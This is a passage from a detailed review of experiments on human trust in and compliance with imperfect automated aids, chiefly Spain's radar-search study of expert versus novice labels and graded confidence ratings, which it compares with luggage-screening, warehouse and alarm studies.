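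*Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) examines how trust changes from moment to moment. It reports that greater transparency "may mitigate" the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to reject a system. This is closer to Spain's proposal than a comparison of average trust, because it concerns how people react to false alarms. But the finding is tentative, and a weaker reaction to errors would help aids whether they were labeled expert or novice.

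#### Better alerts without more levels

Another experiment with the simulated plant suggests that people can benefit from more believable alerts without grading. Sixty students used one of four systems: a binary alarm with a low cut-off, a binary alarm with a higher cut-off, a three-level system or a four-level system. The binary alarm's alerts were right 43% of the time with the low cut-off and 69% of the time with the higher one.

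Only the four-level system and the stricter binary alarm helped students tell faulty containers from good ones better than the low cut-off did. Students with the stricter alarm also missed the fewest faults, although the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did. They probably responded to more of its alerts because those alerts were more often right.

This complicates comparing Spain's experiment with the luggage-screening one. If weapons were rare in the luggage, participants may have lost trust in the alerts because most alerts were wrong, whether or not the aid was binary.

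### When a number helps

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews studies in which users had access to an aid's likely accuracy, and finds mixed results. One of these studies, a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, supports the idea that people judge an aid less harshly when they are given numbers. After participants viewed 200 slides with an aid's help, half of them learned how many errors it had made. They rated its performance more favourably than the other half did. This makes sense if people remember errors too well, as the perfect automation schema proposes, because the true total would correct their memory.

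Other studies in the review found no benefit. Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) asked people to look for targets in simulated sonar returns, and rings showing the likelihood of a target did not seem to help them detect one. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told operators that automation was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" reliable. They found no evidence of better trust or performance than among operators in an earlier study who had not been told this, though comparing across separate studies is weak evidence.

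Du and colleagues argue that it matters which accuracy figure users are given. In their example, an airport aid detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags, but because only 1% of bags contain threats, just 16% of its alerts are right. Both figures are accurate, but they create different expectations. A security officer who reads "95%" may think the aid is broken when about five in six alerts turn out to be false. Reading that 16% of alerts are right should prepare the officer for those false alarms.

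In their own experiment, 60 participants kept a drifting circle on target while an automated detector looked for threats in photographs. Those who knew how often its alerts and silences were right, or how often it was right overall, used the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew its hit and correct-rejection rates. Spain's ratings gave useful information of this kind, the probability of a target when a particular message appeared, so the type of information can't explain any misunderstanding among his students.

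### How Spain's students read low ratings

Spain told students, aloud and in writing, that a higher rating meant a higher probability of a target. A bar filled a horizontal indicator in proportion to the rating and was red at 75%, orange at 50% and yellow at 25%. Many students still misread the ratings. In comments after the experiment, they wrote that they relied on the aid only at 75% because they thought it was wrong at 50% and 25%.

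Spain concludes that students took the rating as a sign of how good the aid was at diagnosis, but this undermines his proposal. If they thought a 25% rating meant that the aid was reporting a target but doing it badly, they would have counted every empty image as a failure. Half of the messages across all three ratings would have been wrong, a worse record than the 70%-reliable luggage aid's. Graded advice would then have given students more errors to hold against an aid labeled as an expert.

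The trust ratings seem to support this reading, but they are weaker evidence than the comments. Trust averaged 3.07 out of 5 at a rating of 75%, compared with about 2.5 at the two lower ratings. But the question was "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?", and the diagnosis was always that a target could be present. A student who understood a 25% rating would have good reason to doubt that diagnosis.

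Trust also fell over time when images were clear. Between the first and third sessions, it dropped from 3.21 to 3.02 for messages rated 75%, and from 2.65 to 2.47 for those rated 25%. The ratings remained accurate, so students who treated them as forecasts had no reason to trust them less. These drops are small and could be due to tiredness, but they aren't evidence that accurate ratings preserved trust in the aid.

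Spain predicted that high ratings would limit how much trust and compliance an expert-labelled aid lost, but the interaction between label, rating and session was not significant for trust either (F = 1.50). His later proposal compares graded aids with binary ones instead of high ratings with low ones. The experiment had no binary aid, so it couldn't test this proposal.

The wording of the messages may have caused some of the confusion. "A target could be present" suggests a target, while a confidence of 25% suggests there probably isn't one. Spain cites Yates and colleagues (1998), whose research on decisions between two options suggests that people should see only confidence figures above 50%. By that rule, the aid should have reported 75% confidence that a target was absent. Spain warns that people also have trouble with negative statements, so this wording would need testing too.

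### Confident advice that is wrong

High stated confidence can make people accept errors they might otherwise have caught. Salvador and Sundstrom (1994), in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, trained people to diagnose faults in a network. An automated system then proposed diagnoses, each with a stated probability, and participants could examine information about the network before accepting or rejecting them. The higher the probability, the more likely participants were to accept a diagnosis, including a wrong one. They also examined less information when the probability was high.

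Graded advice might also preserve an expert-labelled aid's advantage because users who stop checking will miss some of the aid's errors, and they can't penalise an aid for errors they haven't noticed. But this explanation doesn't fit Spain's experiment well, because his students received feedback after every image. It would apply better to a workplace where nobody tells users whether the aid was right.

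Accepting some wrong advice isn't necessarily a mistake. A student who could see nothing in Spain's images did best by following every 75% rating, even though six in 24 of the images with that rating were empty. Following advice is more dangerous when its stated confidence exceeds its actual accuracy, or when users could have found the error by looking. Salvador and Sundstrom's participants had other information to examine, so their reduced checking is the more worrying result.

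People respond similarly to confident human advisers. In an experiment by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) that Spain describes, participants asked an expert for advice, and trusted and followed it more when the expert was confident. Spain's students may likewise have taken his aid's confidence as evidence of competence.

#### Confidence expressed in words

Some aids express confidence in words instead of numbers. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared a binary aid that displayed "Danger" or "Safe" with a graded one that could also display "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less certain. Participants looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-rays of subway passengers' bags. They knew whether their aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and each judged 100 images with each type of aid.

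Detection performance was similar with the two types of alarm at 70% and 80% reliability, but at 90% people did better with the binary alarm. With the graded alarm, their average d′ was 1.87, although they could have reached 2.56 by treating "Danger" and "Warning" as "present" and the other two messages as "absent". They must have overruled good advice, perhaps because the less certain messages encouraged them to.

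With only six people at each level of reliability, one or two unusual participants could have produced this result. Zhou also excluded one person for being less accurate than the aid, a rule that is hard to reconcile with the group's average sensitivity, which was also below the aid's.

The trust questionnaire gives little support to Spain's proposal. At 70% reliability, participants rated the graded alarm highest for competence, faith and perceived reliability, but the differences were not significant. Only one of 15 tests, which also covered a third type of aid that hid "safe" images, was significant, and about one would be expected by chance. In interviews, participants did say they wanted more information from an aid that often made mistakes. Zhou did not report how often participants followed wrong advice.

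Users also can't check words against results as exactly as they can check numbers. If 18 of 24 alerts rated 75% are right, the user can see that the rating was accurate. If four of seven "Warning" messages are false, as in Zhou's 90%-reliable aid, the user has to decide whether "Warning" implied that many false alarms, and a user who expected more from an expert could still feel let down.

### Testing the label and the type of advice together

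Madhavan and Wiegmann varied the label on binary aids, and Spain varied it on a graded aid. The chemical-plant and subway experiments varied the type of alarm but not the label. A direct test of Spain's proposal would have to vary both the label and whether the advice is binary or graded, while keeping the images and the underlying aid the same. If he is right, the expert-labelled aid's advantage should shrink over time with binary advice but not with graded advice.

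Spain's graded aid could easily be made binary for this purpose. It would report "present" where it now gives 75%, "absent" where it gives 25%, and each half the time where it gives 50%. The binary version would be right on about 67% of images, close to the 70% reliability at which the expert advantage reversed in luggage screening.

The experiment would need many participants. Spain had 40 students for each label, and his estimate of the average gap was uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. If answers varied as much as they did in his data, 160 people divided among the four combinations would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points between the gaps with binary and graded advice. That would be enough if the gap were 6 points with graded advice and −6 with binary advice, a difference of 12 points. If the gap with binary advice were zero, the difference would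 be 6 points, and the experiment would need nearly 400 people.

Before they start, participants should also say how many of 24 images they would expect to contain a target if the aid rated each one at 25%. Those who answer "about six" understand the ratings as forecasts. If graded advice works as Spain proposes, it should protect the expert-labelled aid's reputation mainly among these participants.

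## Whether the task explains the difference

The experiments by Madhavan and Wiegmann, Mayer and colleagues and Spain differed in much more than the type of advice.

| | Madhavan and Wiegmann | Mayer and colleagues | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Screening X-rays of luggage for weapons | Matching barcodes while a system monitored the loading of trucks | Searching radar images that disappeared after one second |
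| Type of advice | Binary | Binary | Graded: 25%, 50% or 75% |
| Reliability | 70% or 90% | 90%, then 60% in the last quarter | Each rating matched how often targets appeared |
| Share of cases with a target | Not stated | No direct equivalent, because trucks filled up over time | 50% |
| Errors | Not stated | Only false alarms for half of the participants, only misses for the other half | Messages about empty images, but no misses |
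| How users could discover errors | Not stated | By looking inside the truck | From feedback after every image |
| Number of cases | 200 | 160 | 192, of which 144 came with advice |
| Payoffs | Not stated | 100 points for dispatching a full truck, −200 for dispatching too early, 10 for each barcode | 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one |
| Compliance | Agreeing that a bag held a weapon | Acting on an alert, apparently without looking inside the truck | Any "present" answer after a message, even at 25% |

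The details marked "not stated" could matter a great deal. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that compliance, meaning acting on alerts without checking them, rose by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of alerts that were right (a slope of 0.74). As calculated earlier, 70% of a 70%-reliable aid's alerts are right if half of the cases contain a target, but only 37% are right if one in five do. By Schuler's slope, that difference would change compliance by about 24 points, four times the average gap between Spain's two labels.

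However, rare weapons would lower compliance with both the expert-labelled and the novice-labelled aid. A feature of the task can explain why the experiments disagree only if it changes how quickly the gap in compliance between the two aids closes.

### Difficult images and easy errors

People may lose more trust in an automated aid after an error if they could have got the answer right themselves. Someone who plainly sees a gun in a bag that the aid has cleared may start to doubt its verdicts on other bags, including ones they can't judge. Researchers call this the easy-errors hypothesis. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found support for it in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*. According to Spain, they found that an aid's errors damaged trust more on easy tasks than on difficult ones.

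The doubt isn't always justified, because a machine can fail on cases people find easy and still do well on cases they find hard. But many real aids probably make most of their errors on hard cases. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an aid's advice to decide how to steer a ship safely past another. The experimenters made the aid err more often on harder problems because they considered this plausible for real automation. Spain's aid was equally accurate in clear and noisy images, so students who expected it to do better in clear ones would have been disappointed.

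Difficulty can also determine whether an aid helps. In *New alternative methods of analyzing human behavior in cued target acquisition*, Maltz and Shinar (2003) had people search for targets while an imperfect system cued possible ones. As Spain describes the results, the cues improved performance when poor image quality made the task difficult but worsened it when the task was easy. Maltz and Shinar thought the cues added to people's workload. Spain suggests instead that people noticed the system's errors in the easy condition, lost trust and went back to their own judgement. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so their data can't confirm this.

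Lost trust could explain why the cues brought no benefit but not why they did harm, because people who ignore an aid should do about as well as people who have none. To do harm, the cues must have distracted or misled people. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid improved accuracy on a difficult task and made no significant difference on an easy one. This result matches the benefit that Maltz and Shinar found, but not the harm.

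#### Easy errors in the radar task

Spain used the easy-errors hypothesis to explain his finding that compliance changed at different rates for different ratings only in clear images. In those images, compliance at a 75% rating, for example, held steady for two sessions and then fell from 75% to 63%. He thinks participants noticed more of the aid's errors in clear images, where many of them said targets were easier to detect.

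However, students received feedback after every image, so they could discover the aid's errors as easily in poor images as in clear ones. Even the clear images were hard to judge. With a d′ between 0.45 and 0.79, an unbiased student would judge only about 59% to 65% of them correctly without help, so few of the aid's errors can have looked obvious.

The drop was also small for each student. If each session was a third of a set of 96 images, it contained about eight clear images rated 75%, and the drop was one fewer "present" answer out of eight.

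The result is also consistent with a fall in compliance in poor images. Spain tested whether compliance changed differently at different ratings, and it could have fallen by the same amount at all three. His false-alarm data suggest a general decline. Students wrongly answered "present" to 52% of empty images in the first session, 48% in the second and 45% in the third, and he reports that this trend did not differ significantly between clear and poor images.

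In clear images, students' sensitivity fell from 0.79 at a 25% rating to 0.45 at 75%, which suggests that they relied on the aid more at 75%, sometimes answering "present" whatever they had seen. Spain also cites this fall to suggest that obvious errors led students to stop relying on the aid in these images. But if they had, they would have used their own impressions at every rating, and their sensitivity should have stayed about the same.

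The label may have had a similar effect. For clear images rated 25%, d′ averaged 0.95 among students with the novice-labelled aid and 0.63 among those with the expert-labelled one. At 50%, the averages were 0.79 and 0.49. Students may have trusted their own judgement more when they thought less of the aid, although neither difference would be significant on its own.

#### How difficulty could change the gap between labels

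If people judge an expert especially harshly for errors on easy tasks, the expert-labelled aid should lose its advantage faster when the task is easy. Difficulty could also matter because people who can see whether a target is there need the aid less, so its description should affect their answers less.

The formula for the best response criterion in the section on confidence ratings shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose that half of the images contain a target. After the same message, one student believes there is a 55% chance of a target because the aid is an expert, and another believes there is a 45% chance because it is a novice. If both then use their best criterion, their answers are:

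| Share of "present" answers | Expert-labelled aid | Novice-labelled aid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard images (d′ = 0.2) | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| Easier images (d′ = 0.8) | 59% | 41% | 18 points |

The same small difference in belief produces a much larger gap when the images are hard. Real students were far less decisive than this, but the gaps in Spain's data were also larger for harder images. At a 50% rating, which left students most undecided, the gap was 13 points for poor images and 3 for clear ones.

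Difficulty can therefore explain why the gap varies in size. It might also explain why the gap closed in some experiments, if users came to depend less on the label as they learned to judge cases for themselves. Participants in the warehouse could look inside a truck, and luggage screeners may have recognised many of the weapons, but Spain's students could not look at an image again after the aid's message appeared.

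The luggage experiment can't confirm this account, because neither summary describes how hard the X-rays were to read. Spain's data would provide a better test. If the account is right, the expert advantage should have faded with clear images and lasted with poor ones. His analysis suggests that the gap changed differently for the two kinds of image, but it doesn't show which kind it faded with.

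### False alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses only reliance. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that required mental arithmetic to read. In half the trials, the gauge moved outside its safe range and the student had to press a key.

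Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right in 48 of 80 trials. For some of the students with the imperfect aid, all 32 errors were false alarms, and for others, all were misses. Dixon and colleagues told these students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Share of the aid's verdicts that students agreed with | Perfect aid | False alarms only | Misses only |
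|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms | – | 35% | – |
| Correct silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Misses | – | – | 5% |

Students whose aid gave false alarms accepted most of its correct alerts and rejected about two-thirds of the false ones, so they must often have checked the gauge. Overall, they complied with about 67% of the 72 alerts. Students whose aid only missed faults complied with every alert, which was reasonable because its alerts were never wrong.

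False alarms also affected what students did when the aid was silent. They agreed with it 92% of the time in these cases, almost as often as students with the perfect aid, but they steered less accurately before any alert had sounded. They seem to have been watching the gauge even though this aid never missed a fault. Their final answers alone would not have shown this loss of reliance. Detection was also worse with false alarms (d′ = 2.04) than with misses (2.61) or no aid (3.03). Each group had only about eight students, but the extra monitoring is consistent with Wiczorek and colleagues' finding that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

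False alarms might have this wider effect because people notice them more easily than misses. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. Trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of unreliable aid, but compliance was higher with the aid that tended to miss hazards, and reliance was higher with the one that tended to give false alarms. Participants must have kept track of which messages were likely to be wrong, since a general loss of trust would have lowered both.

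These effects on overall compliance are large, but they don't explain why one label should lose its advantage. In the earlier calculation of ordinary learning, the gap between users' estimates depended on how many cases they had seen, not on how many of those were errors.

Error type could still affect how quickly the gap shrinks, because an aid that often gives false alarms gives users more alerts to learn from. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the aid that gave false alarms produced 72 alerts, while the one that missed faults produced 8. If users start with estimates 23 points apart, as in the earlier calculation, and learn about alerts only by receiving them, the gap would be 5 points after 72 alerts but 16 after 8. An expert label could therefore keep affecting compliance throughout a long session with an aid that rarely gives alerts.

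This can't be why the gap lasted in Spain's experiment. His aid gave 144 messages, 72 of them with empty images, so his students had plenty of opportunity to see the kind of error that most affects compliance. By the same calculation, the gap between their estimates should have shrunk to about 3 points, or to 7 if they learned about each rating separately.

### When the errors occur

According to *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, earlier researchers had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time. In that dissertation's simulated agricultural vehicle, recent errors lowered trust more than earlier ones, and participants took time to adapt to the type of error. Mayer and colleagues' summary of the results reports that older adults adapted more slowly than younger ones and changed their behaviour less.

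The timing of errors differed between the label experiments. In the warehouse experiment, the system made about 12 errors with the first 120 trucks and 16 with the last 40, so participants saw it perform poorly at the end. Spain mixed the ratings at random within each session, which spread the aid's apparent errors fairly evenly. The order of errors in the luggage experiment is unknown.

A small change to the learning calculation shows how timing can affect a user's estimate. Suppose each verdict moves the estimate 5% of the way towards 100% if the verdict is right and 5% of the way towards 0% if it is wrong. Recent verdicts then count more than old ones.

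| Estimated reliability | Expert-labelled aid | Novice-labelled aid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first verdict | 95% | 72% | 23 points |
| If the first verdict is right | 95.25% | 73.4% | 21.85 points |
| If the first verdict is wrong | 90.25% | 68.4% | 21.85 points |

An error lowers the estimate for the expert-labelled aid by 4.75 points and for the novice-labelled aid by only 3.6, although both users follow the same rule. The expert-labelled aid's estimate falls further because it was higher before the error. Researchers who looked only at reactions to errors could mistake this for a special penalty on experts, and would miss that a correct verdict raises the novice-labelled aid's estimate by 1.4 points and the expert-labelled aid's by only 0.25.

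After 40 verdicts, the gap would be about 3 points regardless of when the errors came. Timing therefore affects whether the gap narrows mainly because compliance with the expert-labelled aid falls or because compliance with the novice-labelled one rises. Timing could reverse the gap only if users also gave extra weight to an expert's errors. In that case, a run of errors at the end would reduce compliance more for the expert-labelled aid. The warehouse experiment had such a run, but Mayer and colleagues found no significant difference between the descriptions in that block.

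### Experience and the cost of checking

Compliance with an imperfect aid can rise as people gain experience. In Schuler and Yang's steering experiment, the share of alerts that students acted on without checking nearly doubled, with almost all of the rise coming by the third quarter of the session. This happened even though only 70% of the binary aid's alerts were right and students received feedback after every trial.

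Much of this rise came from students who stopped checking almost entirely. The number who acted on more than 90% of alerts without checking grew from 4 to 16, while the number who did so on fewer than 10% fell only from 19 to 15.

The scoring helps explain why students stopped checking. In each ten-second trial, steering earned up to 10 points and detection up to 5. A correct report of a threat lost half a point per second, and a wrong answer earned nothing. With 70% of alerts right, a student who reported a threat after one second without checking would average 3.15 points (0.7 × 4.5). A student who checked first, reported real threats after four seconds and dismissed the false alarms would average 3.6 points (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5). Checking would gain less than half a point on detection and put some of the 10 steering points at risk.

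The warehouse scoring encouraged more caution by penalizing dispatching a truck too early far more than looking inside. Students whose warehouse system made false alarms complied less over time, even while it was 90% reliable, whereas compliance rose with the less reliable system. Whether compliance rises or falls seems to depend heavily on how much people lose by checking and by being wrong.

Schuler and Yang didn't label their aid as an expert or novice, so their results concern only the overall level of compliance. Schuler's later experiments give slightly more evidence of how quickly a label's influence might fade. Participants who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to work it out. Spain's ratings gave students similar information, so experience should have closed the gap between the labels sooner in his experiment.

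*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines experience and how noticeable an aid's errors are. It distinguishes the sensitivity of users' reliability estimates from their calibration. Sensitivity, which here does not mean d′, is whether the estimates rise and fall with the aid's actual reliability, and calibration is whether they match it.

A label could distort calibration without affecting sensitivity. For example, a group might estimate that two aids are 77% and 97% reliable when the true figures are 70% and 90%, recognising the 20-point difference but rating both aids 7 points too high. In Spain's experiment, students' reliability estimates were about 6 points higher for the expert-labelled aid than for the novice-labelled one at the end of each half, so experience had not clearly removed the difference. But each student used only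 one aid, so the experiment can't show whether their estimates would have followed a change in reliability.

### How payoffs could preserve the gap

People with different beliefs about an aid may still make the same decisions, depending partly on the payoffs. The payoffs can therefore affect the difference in compliance between the expert and novice labels, as well as the overall level of compliance.

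In the warehouse, a student who acted on a false alarm lost 200 points instead of earning 100, a difference of 300. A student who thought that 95% of alerts were right would expect acting without looking to reduce their score by an average of 15 points per alert (0.05 × 300), while one who thought that 72% were right would expect a reduction of 84 points. If looking meant missing three barcodes, or 30 points, the first student should act at once and the second should look.

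If both students had learned from 100 alerts, 90 of them right, their estimates in the earlier calculation would be 90.8% and 87.0%. The first would expect to lose about 28 points by acting without looking, and the second about 39. Their beliefs would differ by less than 4 percentage points, but the first should still act and the second should still look. Both should look if it meant giving up only one barcode, and neither should if it meant giving up ten. The gap in compliance could therefore last much longer for some students than for others, even if they all learned at the same rate.

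The same sharp cut-off could turn a slight reversal in beliefs into a visible reversal in behaviour. Luggage screeners with the 70%-reliable aid thought it was more reliable when it had the novice label. If following an alert was only just worthwhile, this small difference could have led more of them to follow the novice-labelled aid.

Spain's payoffs could have preserved the expert advantage in a different way. The gap between the expert and novice labels was largest for poor images rated 50%, where extra "present" answers made no difference to the average score. Students could learn from feedback that half of those images were empty, but this gave them no reason to change how often they answered "present". Those with the expert-labelled aid could therefore have kept answering "present" more often than those with the novice-labelled aid until the end, even after learning exactly how accurate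 the aid was.
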